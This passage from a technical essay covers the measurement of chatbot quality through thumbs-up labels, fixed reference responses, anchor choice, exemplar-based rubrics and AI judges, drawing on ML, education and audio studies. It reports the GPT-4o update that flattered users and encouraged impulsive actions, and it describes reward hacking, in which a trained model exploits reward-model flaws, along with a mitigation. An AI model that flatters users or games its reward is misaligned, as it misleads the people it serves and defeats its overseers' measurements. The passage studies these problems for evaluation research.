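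The results support only part of this theory. The advantage of an action that the dog always takes is zero, so people whose dog had been "alright" all along should have given neutral feedback. Instead, they gave the harshest feedback on average, although it didn't differ significantly from that of people whose dog had got worse. They may have been punishing the dog for failing to improve, or comparing its behaviour partly with the best route. The experimenters also told participants beforehand how good their dog was, a cue that chatbot users get less directly.

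If feedback does work like an advantage, an algorithm that treats it as a fixed score can fail badly. TAMER, an older method, learns a target value for each action from the trainer's ratings. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to teach a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession. When they later gave the robot a single reward for staying, it drove forward, because that reward was smaller than the earlier total and so lowered the target for staying.

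Their own algorithm, COACH, makes an action more likely after any feedback above zero and less likely after any feedback below zero. In simulations where a program gave advantage-style feedback, COACH learned fastest, and 29% of TAMER's runs failed to reach the goal within the step limit in any of 100 attempts. TAMER did slightly better when the feedback followed a fixed standard. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, later found that COACH can also settle on poor behavior, even with advantage feedback. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for three kinds of feedback.

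COACH applies each piece of feedback as it arrives, while the learner still behaves roughly as it did when the trainer judged it. A chatbot developer may reuse a thumbs-up from January to train a much better model in June. If the user meant "better than this chatbot usually does", the label is out of date by then. KTO's moving reference point, z0, doesn't correct for this, because it measures how far the current model has moved from its frozen copy, not how good the chatbot was when the user clicked.

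### What users rewarded in GPT-4o

Even when the threshold for a "desirable" label stays fixed, the label can measure the wrong thing. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

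OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and the company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The clicks were one of several suspected causes, so the episode doesn't show how much they contributed on their own. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

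A thumbs-up records that an answer satisfied the user at that moment. It doesn't distinguish useful advice from pleasant agreement, and someone who clicks right after reading may not know yet whether the advice was good. Comparisons wouldn't necessarily have helped, since OpenAI's trial with a small group of users looked positive, and such trials use side-by-side preferences as well as thumbs. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the users' response.

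### Repairing old labels

For some tasks, a program can apply the threshold instead of a person. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, trained code models with KTO on labels from unit tests, which check whether code gives the right result. A unit test applies the same standard every month. They labeled each function separately, because a single "undesirable" label for a whole program would penalize its correct functions along with the faulty one. When they used a language model instead of tests to judge individual functions, it marked too many as failing, and training on its labels gave worse results. Unit tests only work when there is a right answer to check against, which most chatbot conversations lack.

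When people must judge, the easiest precaution is to store the date, the wording raters were given and the model version with every label. A developer can then fit a separate threshold for each period in a model that also includes comparisons, since dates alone can't show whether answers improved or raters became more lenient.

Balancing by period applies KTO's weighting rule within each period, so that desirable and undesirable labels have equal total weight. In the example with A, B and C, this reduces the push on B from +0.24 to +0.04 in the first period and from −0.24 to −0.04 in the second. But it works only because both periods contain the same responses. Suppose the threshold stays at 1.0 and the model improves, so that raters in the second period see B, C and D. They approve of most responses, so balancing makes each "undesirable" label count 3.7 times as much as a "desirable" one.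 The labels now push B down, although 62% of raters still approve of it. Balancing also treats every period as half good and half bad, which removes the zero point that made these labels worth collecting.

Jung and colleagues reweight examples more selectively. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up come from writing prompts and most thumbs-down from coding prompts. To correct for this, they train a small classifier to estimate how likely each prompt is to come from the thumbs-up data, then reweight the thumbs-down examples so that their mix of prompts matches. A developer could add the date to the classifier's input, but they didn't test this, and like simple balancing, it would not distinguish a better model from more lenient raters.

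Relabeling a fixed set of outputs can distinguish the two. If approval of stored responses like B falls from 62% to 38%, the log-odds have dropped by 1.0, so the threshold has probably risen by the same amount. The 95% margin of error is about ±0.4 with 200 independent labels in each period, and ±0.2 with 1,000. The set should consist mainly of borderline outputs, since approval of excellent ones hardly changes. It should also include outputs with different strengths, so that a change of criteria shows up as approval rising for some and falling for others.

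Even if a developer knows the size of a shift, they can't convert the old labels, because a "desirable" label doesn't show how far above the threshold the output was. The direction of the shift does show which labels to check first. After standards rise, an output that was below the old threshold is also below the new one, so old "undesirable" labels mostly remain valid and the doubtful ones are the old "desirable" labels. In the example, with 100 first-period labels for each of A, B and C, 182 would be desirable. If the raters perceived the responses exactly as before but applied the higher threshold, about 64 of those 182 would change to undesirable, and none of the other 118 would. When standards loosen, the developer should recheck the old "undesirable" labels instead.

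## Does comparing every output with one fixed response give a lasting scale?

A developer can store one answer to each prompt as a *reference response* and have raters compare every new output with it, whereas the threshold behind an old thumbs-up can't be stored. An output's score is its win rate, w, the share of raters who prefer it to the reference. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the logit of the win rate, ln(w / (1 − w)), equals the output's lead over the reference in latent quality.

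Suppose response B from the earlier example, with a quality of 1.5, is the reference:

| Quality of the output | Win rate against B | Logit of the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (response A) | 27% | −1.0 |
| 2.5 (response C) | 73% | +1.0 |
| 3.5 (response D) | 88% | +2.0 |
| 6.0 | 98.9% | +4.5 |
| 7.0 | 99.6% | +5.5 |

As in any comparison, a shift cancels: if the raters' acceptance threshold rises from 1.0 to 2.0, every figure stays the same.

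A score of zero here means "as good as B", and B may or may not be acceptable. To find out, the developer can also ask raters. At the lower threshold 62% say B is acceptable, which puts it 0.5 above the threshold, and at the higher one 38% do, which puts it 0.5 below. C leads B by 1.0, so it is 1.5 above the lower threshold and 0.5 above the higher one. Those positions correspond to approval rates of 82% and 62%, exactly the rates raters would give C if asked directly. So in principle, only the reference needs regular absolute judgments.

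Public benchmarks have made the design common, usually with an AI model as the judge. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes the procedure for Arena-Hard v2.0, whose stored references come from o3-mini, an OpenAI model. The judge compares each new answer with o3-mini's answer to the same prompt, then repeats the comparison with the order reversed, because AI judges often favor an answer for its position. A win counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and the answer's score is the average of the two results.

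### A separate zero for every prompt

Bradley–Terry training leaves the constant c(x) undetermined for each prompt. Setting the reference response's score to zero on every prompt determines the constant, but scores are then comparable across prompts only if the references are equally good.

Suppose the reference answer to a math question has a quality of 0.5 and the reference cover letter has a quality of 2.5. A new math answer and a new cover letter, both with a quality of 1.5, then win 73% and 27% of their comparisons, respectively. A developer who pooled all the answers and kept those with the highest win rates would keep the math answer and discard the equally good letter. This is less of a problem for a leaderboard, because every model is compared with the same references, but a reference model that is bad at math will make all its competitors look good at math.

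Averaging win rates across prompts also distorts the scale. If a model leads the reference by 3.0 logits on one prompt and trails it by 1.0 on another, its average lead is 1.0. Its win rates on the two prompts are 95% and 27%, which average 61%, and the logit of 61% is 0.45. Benchmarks rarely have enough comparisons per prompt to calculate a separate logit for each, so their overall scores understate the lead of a model whose results vary this way between prompts.

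### When everything beats the reference

C and D differ in quality by 1.0, and so do the last two outputs in the table, which have qualities of 6 and 7. With about 50 comparisons of each output against B, the expected difference between C and D is statistically significant. The last two outputs need about 1,200 comparisons each. The scale has *saturated* there, because nearly every comparison has the same result and another one adds almost no information. If the reference had a quality of 6.5 instead, the same two outputs would win 38% and 62% of the time, and about 30 comparisons of each would be enough.

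Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the choice of reference matters. They had five AI judges compare every pair of 22 models on each of 750 prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. For each judge, they fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking to all the comparisons. They then took each model in turn as the fixed reference, or *anchor*, ranked models by their win rate against it, and checked how well that ranking matched the full one.

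Their measure of agreement, Kendall's tau, is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and 0 when they agree on only half the pairs. These are some of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

| Anchor | Agreement with the full ranking | Agreement with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena | Informative comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | .957 | .514 | 57.8% |
| o3 Mini | .948 | .486 | 61.1% |
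| Qwen3 32B | .905 | .581 | 59.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | .827 | .448 | 50.9% |
| o3 | .818 | .324 | 45.5% |

Gemma was in the middle of the full ranking and o3 was at the top. With Gemma as the anchor, 5 of the 231 pairs of models came out in the wrong order, compared with 21 when o3 was the anchor. o3 was the worst anchor with all five judges, whether Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the results with the full ranking or the human ranking.

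The evidence against weak anchors is less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick did badly as an anchor when DeepSeek-V3 was the judge, but better than average with two other judges, which may not have ranked it as low. But in a replication with 11 models on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the weak Falcon 40B was by far the worst anchor (.600, against .964 for the two best). Agreement with the human ranking doesn't fully follow the pattern either. Qwen3 235B was one of the worst anchors for recovering the full ranking (.844) but the second best for matching people (.571). DeepSeek-V3's full ranking agreed with the human one at only .495, so even an anchor that reproduced that full ranking perfectly would have left most of the disagreement with people.

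The last column shows why o3 did so badly as an anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt *informative* about two models if the models get different verdicts against the anchor. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts give little information about which of the others is better. They give any at all only because the judges also recorded whether a loss was slight or clear.

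An anchor in the middle of the ranking is best because it separates the most pairs of models. Suppose 20 models always perform in the same order. A middle anchor has 10 models above it and 10 below, so it separates 10 × 10 = 100 of the 190 pairs, while an anchor at the top separates none. Real models do better on some prompts than on others, so even o3 gave some information as an anchor.

Uninformative comparisons make a benchmark effectively smaller. Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts that separate them. A developer needs 617 such prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. That takes 1,012 prompts in total with the most informative anchor and 1,372 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750. A test that also uses the difference between slight and clear wins needs about 930 with a typical anchor. If the better model does better on 60% of the prompts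 that separate them, 251 prompts in total are enough with the most informative anchor and 341 with o3.

The choice of anchor can affect agreement with the human ranking more than the choice of judge does, though developers usually think harder about the judge. Switching from the worst anchor to the best changed a given judge's agreement by between .16 and .30, while switching judges changed the average agreement by .17.

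All five judges were AI models, so the findings extend to human raters only by inference. Saturation should affect human raters too, because a comparison gives no information when its result is already certain, whoever makes it. But the size of the effect may differ, because raters who make more random errors produce win rates closer to 50%, so the scale would saturate later for them.

A team can avoid a bad anchor without running the full experiment. Estimates of each anchor's informativeness from as few as three models and ten prompts correlated at more than .86 with the results from the full benchmark. Keeping a good anchor over time is harder. Don-Yehiya and colleagues note that the best anchor is about as capable as the models under comparison, so the anchor has to change if those models improve.

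### Replacing a reference

A developer can change the reference without losing the scale, as long as raters compare the old reference directly with the new one. Suppose D replaces B. D beats B 88% of the time, so D scores +2.0 on the old scale. An output with a quality of 6 beats D 92% of the time, a lead of 2.5. Adding 2.0 gives 4.5, its score against B. Developers also need far fewer comparisons to tell this output from one with a quality of 7, because the two outputs' win rates are 92% and 97% against D, but 98.9% and 99.6% against B.

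Without that direct comparison, the old and new scores have no connection. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits ratings separately for each group of models and fixes one reference at zero in each group, so the difference between ratings from two groups isn't meaningful.

It is better to replace the reference early. If a developer waits until the new reference has a quality of 5.5, it beats B 98% of the time, and the comparison between the two references has saturated. With 1,000 comparisons, the estimated quality gap between them has a 95% margin of error of ±0.47. Comparing each reference with D instead, 500 times each, reduces the margin to ±0.38. The error shifts all later scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect comparisons among new outputs, but it does affect any claim about how much models have improved since B was the reference. The errors also accumulate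 with each replacement.

Adding the same number to every new score aligns the old and new scales only on average. If D beats B easily on coding prompts and barely on letters, adding 2.0 to every new score makes the coding scores too low and the letter scores too high. Calculating a separate adjustment for each type of prompt helps, but it takes more comparisons.

### Do the leads add up?

The sum "2.5 over D plus 2.0 over B" assumes that preferences are *transitive*, meaning that raters who prefer X to Y and Y to Z should also prefer X to Z. In the Bradley–Terry model, the leads should also add up. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with two AI judges on AlpacaEval prompts, looking for cycles in which the judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

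With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles occurred on 4% to 8% of prompts, depending on which three models it was comparing. They were most common when all three were about equally good. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles on 21% to 23% of prompts, close to the 25% expected from a judge that flipped a coin for each pair. Many of these cycles came from the order of the answers, which influenced GPT-3.5-Turbo on more than 96% of prompts. But GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even where the order made no difference. Xu and colleagues suspect that when answers are close in quality, a judge's hidden criteria can work like rock-paper-scissors.

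When the results were averaged over all the prompts and both orders, there were no longer any cycles in which three models beat each other in a circle, but the leads still didn't quite add up. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. If the leads added up, GPT-4-Turbo would also have beaten Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. A developer who linked GPT-4-Turbo to Opus through GPT-4o would have underestimated its lead by 0.19 logits, about as large as the sampling error from 1,000 comparisons.

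Small discrepancies can still change a ranking. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models 20 times, using each model once as the reference, and only 20% of the models had the same rank every time. The rankings are more stable than this suggests, because two close models that swap places both count as having moved. Comparing every model with every other one raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena only from .950 to .964. It also takes many more comparisons, because each new model has to be compared with all the existing ones instead of a single reference. Xu and colleagues also designed a tournament that picks opponents of similar strength. It needs only about five matches to add a model to a list of 20 and gave nearly identical results.

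The study used no human judges and mentions cycles in human judgments only as a possibility. People could well produce them, for example if they notice accuracy when comparing one pair and tone when comparing another. A developer can check with fairly little effort by keeping two or three references. If the gap between two outputs depends on which reference is used, the scores are less precise than their margins of error suggest.

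### Rewarding a model for beating a reference

Some developers now use this method to train models as well as to test them. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write long articles. An AI judge compared each new article with a reference article. A winning article earned a reward of 1, a tied one earned half as much, and a losing one earned nothing. The trained model scored 86.98 on WritingBench, a test of writing, compared with 84.50 for a model trained on the judge's absolute scores and 83.71 for the model before this training.

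The quality of the reference mattered here too. Training against the best available article for each prompt lowered the score to 82.51, below that of the untrained model. Lei and colleagues explain that the model almost never won at first, so it had few successes to learn from. They also warn that weak references saturate, but they found only a mild effect, since training against the untrained model's own articles still reached 86.80.

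Lei and colleagues' solution was to give each prompt a series of increasingly good references. The model's article is first compared with one it wrote earlier, and each time it beats a reference, the next comparison uses a better one. Across three writing benchmarks, the average score was 84.49, compared with 83.41 without any ordering by difficulty. The method works as a curriculum, but it doesn't provide a lasting scale, because a reward of 1 stands for higher quality at the end of training than at the beginning. Lei and colleagues also always put the model's article second, where the judge was biased against it, so the article had to be somewhat better than the reference to earn a tie. This raises the zero point by an unknown amount.

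*Writing-Zero* (2025) found that any stored response soon became too weak a reference, so it picks one of the model's current outputs at random and compares the others in the group with it. Another option is to compare all the outputs with each other, but *MatrixReward* (2026) notes that the number of pairs grows quickly. A group of 8 outputs has 28 pairs, against 8 comparisons with a stored reference. Neither approach could show whether the model is better this month than last, because the standard improves along with the model.

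Saturation, a nuisance in measurement, can be useful in training. A model under training may discover flaws in the reward model and exploit them instead of improving, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replaced the reward model's raw score with

reward = σ(score of the output − score of the reference)

The reward is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a rater would prefer the output to the reference. With B as the reference, raising an output's score from 1.5 to 2.5 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 6 to 7 adds only 0.007. The model being trained therefore gains almost nothing from reaching extreme scores, which are most likely to come from a flaw in the reward model.

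In the main experiment, the model trained on raw scores collapsed, with a length-adjusted win rate of 0.1% against the model it started from. The model trained on the new reward reached 70.8%, and a single reference per prompt was enough. Most of the benefit may come from limiting the reward rather than from the reference itself, since a method that only rescaled rewards to a fixed range reached 67.0%. The gain was smaller with GRPO, a different training algorithm. *Echo-N1* (2025), on training a model for empathetic conversation, found a more modest effect. With a reference answer, reward hacking began after about 4,000 training samples instead of 3,000.

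### Calling the reference 100

In *magnitude estimation*, a method older than chatbots, raters see a reference with a fixed number, such as 100, and give an output 200 if it seems twice as good or 50 if it seems half as good. A win rate can't rise any further once every rater prefers the output to the reference, but these scores can still measure how much better the output is.

Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, added ranking to magnitude estimation by having raters give numbers to the outputs of several systems side by side. They tested this on three programs that wrote short descriptions of restaurants, and compared it with a six-point rating scale and with ordinary magnitude estimation, where raters judged one output at a time. The table shows agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect.

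| Question | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | .41 | .60 | .68 |
| Naturalness | .12 | .27 | .42 |

These figures come from raters who judged one question at a time. When raters answered all the questions together, RankME's agreement on quality fell to .10, so separating the questions affected agreement more than the format did.

It's less clear that the numbers added anything beyond the order. When Novikova and colleagues used only which output won each comparison, the three systems ranked in the same order. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) used TrueSkill, a rating method based on wins, losses and ties, to calculate the competition's results from 2,979 five-way RankME judgments of quality and 4,239 of naturalness.

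The number attached to the reference can also influence the raters. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, had 40 people rate chatbot replies against a human reply that always had the value 100. Another 40 saw the same human replies with values calculated by a formula. Agreement on coherence was .92 with the fixed value and .81 with the calculated ones, so the constant 100 made raters more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. In both groups, ratings of coherence and readability were strongly correlated (.79 and .77), while on a six-point scale they were nearly unrelated (.10). Santhanam and Shaikh think raters may have stayed close to the number they were given, whichever quality they were rating.

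In magnitude estimation, as in a win rate, a shift in a rater's standards cancels out, but a stretch in their scale doesn't. A rater who used to write 200 for a lead of 1.0 may later require a lead of 2.0 before calling an output "twice as good". Preference strength labels have the same problem.

### When the reference itself gets worse

Raters can change their opinion of the fixed response even though its text stays the same. Suppose the fixed response is B from the earlier example of a change of criteria, where its quality of 1.5 consisted of 0.3 for accuracy and 1.2 for thoroughness. Two other outputs both have a quality of 2.5, one with 2.0 for accuracy and 0.5 for thoroughness, and the other with 1.0 for accuracy and 1.5 for thoroughness. Both beat B 73% of the time. If raters stop caring about thoroughness, B's quality drops to 0.3 and the other two drop to 2.0 and 1.0, so they now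 beat B 85% and 67% of the time. The first seems to have improved and the second to have declined, although nobody has edited either.

Outdated facts can have a similar effect. A reference that correctly named South Africa's president when the developer stored it will start losing to nearly every output once someone else takes office. With AI judges, the criteria can change suddenly when the developer switches to a new judge model. The five judges in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study read the same answers from 22 models but ranked the models differently.

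With only one reference, a developer can't tell whether a higher win rate means that outputs have improved or that raters now think less of the reference. If the developer keeps a second reference with different strengths, raters can compare the two references every month. A shift in their preference can reveal that their criteria have changed, but it can't be used to correct the scores for that change.

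## Do example outputs keep a rubric from drifting?

A single reference response works best for judging outputs of about the same quality. A series of stored responses, from poor to excellent, covers a wider range, and raters can use it to score outputs directly.

Most rubrics describe each score in words instead. Given a description like "4: accurate and helpful, with minor omissions", raters decide for themselves which omissions are minor, and they may decide differently next year. A *behaviorally anchored* rubric describes what a rater would observe at each score, which leaves less room for interpretation but doesn't eliminate it. Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*, used five-point scales of this type to rate what surgeons say to trainees during operations. After a training session, two human raters agreed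 well on how encouraging a remark was (0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but less well on how timely it was (0.44).

Example outputs give raters something to compare a new output with. Suppose responses A, B, C and D, with qualities of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, are the examples for scores of 1 to 4. A new output with a quality of 2.0 should beat A 82% of the time, B 62%, C 38% and D 18%, so it belongs between B and C. These percentages stay the same when raters' standards shift. If the rubric described the scores only in words, the same output could drop from "good" to "fair" because raters had started to expect more from a "good" answer.

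A stretch also does less damage, because raters who change their minds about whether the output is closer to B or to C can only move its score between the scores of B and C. All of this assumes that raters compare the output with the exemplars instead of giving whatever number feels right.

### How schools build a scale from children's writing

Education researchers have developed this idea into a two-stage method. Teachers first compare many scripts in pairs, which puts the scripts on one scale. A few of these scripts then serve as *calibrated exemplars*, and teachers score new scripts by comparing them with the exemplars.

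*A Two-Stage Method for Obtaining Reliable Teacher Assessments of Writing* (Humphry and Heldsinger, 2020) tested it on stories by children aged 5 to 12. In the first stage, 23 teachers made 3,532 comparisons among 160 stories, and a Bradley–Terry model turned their choices into a scale. Humphry and Heldsinger rescaled it to a standard deviation of 80 points and chose 17 exemplars about 20 points apart. That gap equals 0.85 logits, so teachers should prefer each exemplar to the one below it about 70% of the time.

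In the second stage, teachers saw a story on screen next to the 17 exemplars and notes on the typical features of writing at each level. They decided whether the story matched an exemplar or fell between two. A teacher who starts in the middle and keeps halving the range needs only four or five comparisons, not 17.

Two groups of teachers scored the same 25 stories. On average, a teacher's scores correlated at .90 with the mean of the other teachers' scores in one group and at .93 in the other. Teachers took about 7.4 minutes per story. In an earlier trial with younger children's writing, the average correlations ranged from .90 to .98, even though teachers had the exemplars without notes.

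A larger trial used narrative and persuasive scripts that students aged 8 to 15 wrote for Australia's national tests. Assessors compared 160 scripts to build a scale of 36 exemplars, then matched 2,380 new scripts to it. Their scores were generally reliable, and they worked reasonably fast once they knew the scale, though the researchers suggested simplifying it. Pairwise comparison alone would have been far slower. Each story in Humphry and Heldsinger's first stage took part in about 44 comparisons, and at that rate 2,380 scripts would need more than 52,000 comparisons.

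Even with the exemplars, though, some teachers scored more harshly than others. In Humphry and Heldsinger's two groups, teachers' average scores for the same 25 stories had standard deviations of 16 and 14 points, while random errors would produce only about 6. The harshest teachers scored about 30 points below the rest, or one and a half times the gap between exemplars. Harshness would cancel out in a pure comparison, so perhaps these teachers read the new story more critically than an exemplar whose score they already knew.

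It's also unclear whether exemplars produced better agreement than a written rubric would have, because no group scored the same stories with a written rubric alone. Humphry and Heldsinger say the correlations were very similar to unpublished ones from marker training for an earlier state test. If so, the main advantage may be that teachers needed little training. The researchers also disclose that they have commercialized software for the method.

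### Setting the pass mark separately

The first stage fixes the distances between exemplars but can't determine which of them are good enough, so someone has to choose a *cut score*, the point on the scale where a pass or a particular grade begins.

In another Australian project, teachers looked at eight exemplars for each school year, ordered by quality, and picked the one that best represented each grade from A to E. The median choice for an A was 5.8 logits in Year 4, 6.9 in Year 6 and 8.0 in Year 8. The teachers expected more from older students, and because all the exemplars were on one scale, the researchers could measure how much more. A cut score can then be set between two grades, for example at 2.2 logits in Year 4, halfway between the median choices for B and C.

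The 11 Year 4 teachers agreed less about what a C looked like than about an A. Their choices had a standard deviation of 1.8 logits for a C and 0.7 for an A. With that much disagreement, a panel of 11 can locate the average standard for a C only to within about 1.2 logits.

For AI outputs, a developer could ask raters to name the weakest exemplar they would accept. Raters with an acceptance threshold of 1.0 would name B. If their threshold rose to 2.0, they would name C, and the developer could raise the cut score without changing any old quality scores. An output that scored 1.7 would then fail, although it passed under the old threshold. Developers can't update old thumbs-up ratings this way.

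This is a strong argument for exemplars, but it depends on the scale staying fixed, which the school studies didn't test over several years. They measured agreement between different people but didn't check whether the same people would place the same script at the same point later. Humphry and Heldsinger also limit their conclusions to primary schools, where the longest texts were four pages. A simple, direct test would be to mix a few already scored scripts into each year's batch, without telling the raters, and check whether those scripts' positions on the scale change.

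### Why fixed anchors weren't enough in audio tests

Audio researchers have much more experience with built-in examples. In *MUSHRA* (Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor), listeners rate several versions of the same recording from 0 to 100. They also hear the high-quality original, labeled as the reference. The versions they rate include an unlabeled copy of the original and a deliberately degraded version called the *anchor*. Engineers designed the test for audio of intermediate quality, and speech researchers later adopted it for synthetic voices.

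Cooper and Yamagishi describe an earlier experiment in which researchers kept the anchors the same and changed the other samples. Scores still depended on whether the test contained more good or more bad samples. The range effect found in ordinary speech ratings therefore also occurs when anchors are included.

MUSHRA listeners hear the anchor but still choose a number for every recording, including the anchor itself. In the two-stage school method, teachers instead place a script among exemplars whose values are already fixed. The audio result therefore suggests that showing raters examples may not be enough to make them use a scale consistently, but it is weaker evidence against a method where the placement is the score.

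The reference caused a different problem by making the gap between human and synthesized speech look larger than it did in direct comparisons. Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking MUSHRA*, collected 246,000 ratings from 492 listeners of Hindi and Tamil speech. In Tamil, the best of three synthesizers scored 71 in MUSHRA and the human reference scored 85. But when other listeners compared the two without knowing which was which, they slightly preferred the synthesizer, by 0.24 on a scale from −3 to +3. In Hindi, the best synthesizer trailed the reference by 16.5 points, yet listeners who compared them directly found them nearly equal.

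Varadhan and colleagues call this *reference-matching bias*. Listeners seem to have marked speech down for differing from the reference, for example in its rhythm, even when it sounded just as natural. The Hindi anchor, a human recording with the high frequencies removed, scored 71, above all three synthesizers. The filtering had lowered its sound quality but kept the original speaker's intonation.

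The MUSHRA standard can make this worse. Its screening rule excludes listeners who rate the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of items, on the assumption that nothing could be better than the reference. When Varadhan and colleagues applied stricter cutoffs of this type, the synthesizers' scores fell and the reference's score rose.

They tried two changes. One removed the labeled reference but kept the hidden copy. The other gave listeners a scoresheet on which they counted mispronunciations, unnatural pauses and other faults, and rated liveliness, voice quality and rhythm. A formula then calculated the overall score. The table shows how far the best synthesizer trailed the human recording.

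| Version of the test | Gap in Hindi | Gap in Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| Standard MUSHRA | 16.5 | 13.8 |
| No labeled reference | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Scoresheet | 15.3 | 5.8 |
| Both changes | 3.0 | 4.9 |

Removing the label helped in both languages. In a smaller English test, making both changes reduced the gap from 9.4 points to 1.1.

The scoresheet cut the standard deviation of the scores by 43% in Hindi and 53% in Tamil, though not clearly in English, and took listeners nearly twice as long. Some of that reduction is to be expected, because every listener used the same formula. The formula also changed what the scores meant. For Tamil, the researchers had made a deliberately bad anchor, with flattened pitch, mispronunciations and missing words. It scored 20 in standard MUSHRA, 45 with the scoresheet and 55 with both changes. The order of the systems stayed almost the same across the versions,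 but a cut score set in one version could not have been used in another.

Adding systems to a test didn't always change the other systems' scores much. Varadhan and colleagues added a stronger synthesizer to the Hindi test and included one of the existing ones twice. The two copies scored 69.0 and 68.5, and the three original synthesizers stayed within 1.6 points of their earlier scores, but the human reference fell by 8 points.

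Raters could match chatbot answers to exemplars in the same way. If the exemplar for a 4 is a bulleted list, a rater may mark down an equally good answer in paragraphs. Humphry and Heldsinger's instructions to judge whether a script was "qualitatively similar" to an exemplar might encourage this too. Asking whether an answer is better or worse than the exemplar would be safer, as would showing two exemplars with different strengths at each score.

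### Scored examples in prompts for AI judges

Developers can put example outputs in an AI judge's prompt, which makes it easy to test the same judge with and without them. If the examples led different models to give similar scores, it would be safer to switch judge models.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) found that example outputs did keep a rubric from drifting. Five AI models gave marks out of 100 to 55 scripts, each containing five short physics essays. In one condition, the prompt included five other scripts, chosen to range from weak to strong, along with their human marks. The human markers' average was 66.3.

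| What the models received | Average mark | Error of the models' combined mark | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 52.4 | 13.4 | .09 |
| Written mark scheme | 53.6 | 12.9 | −.04 |
| Mark scheme and five exemplars | 64.0 | 3.2 | .03 |

The written scheme hardly changed how harshly the models marked, but the exemplars removed most of the harshness. The exemplars also made the models' average errors more similar. These ranged from 9.6 to 25.1 marks across models without guidance, and from 3.0 to 5.9 with exemplars.

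The models still couldn't put the essays in the right order, and neither could the people, whose rankings correlated with one another at only .05 on average. With so little agreement, a low error means little. Judging from how much the human marks varied, a program that gave every essay 66 would have an error of about 2.3, lower than the models' 3.2. The models evidently learned from the exemplars what marks people usually give, but there is no sign that they learned to recognize a good essay.

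*Benchmarking LLM Judges* makes a related recommendation for voice assistants.

According to *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), calibrating AI scores to human scores is reasonable where annotators agree, but where they disagree, the rubric needs improvement.

A wrong example can make marking less accurate. Yeadon and colleagues had models mark answers to school and textbook physics questions with the correct solution, a deliberately false one or none. The error of the combined mark was 8% of the available marks with the correct solution, 13% with none and 32% with the false one. The models still ranked the answers fairly well with the false solution (.77, compared with .85 with none). By analogy, an example output with the wrong score could make a judge too harsh or too lenient on everything while leaving its rankings mostly intact, so a developer who checked only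 the rankings might miss the problem.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, also found that examples affect the scale more than the ranking. Three open models rated medical advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, and their scores had only 32% of the spread of human scores. Adding human-rated examples to the prompt raised this to 62%, but the correlation with human scores rose only from .08 to .12.

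Examples may improve AI judges' rankings on some tasks. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) gave two AI judges a high-, a medium- and a low-scoring example. When the judges rated how well chatbot answers followed instructions, agreement with human rankings (Kendall's tau) rose from .54 to .59 for GPT-4o and from .47 to .58 for a Llama model, though neither rise was statistically significant. On school essays, a rubric with examples and extra context usually improved GPT-4o's agreement on individual qualities such as word choice (.45 to .55). For Llama, agreement on word choice fell from .55 to .51. Because the essay rubric added examples and context together, the examples may not account for all of these changes.

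In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026), an AI judge picked the best of four responses by scoring each from 1 to 10. It chose correctly 71.7% of the time without an example, 72.4% with a good example and its score, and 73.8% with a bad one. Averaging eight scores for each response raised accuracy to 81.5%, and examples then changed it by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

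But this isn't a good test of what exemplars are for. All four responses answered the same prompt, so harshness that affected them equally would cancel out. The exemplar's score also came from an AI model, not a person, so it couldn't bring the judge closer to human standards.

### When outputs outgrow the exemplars

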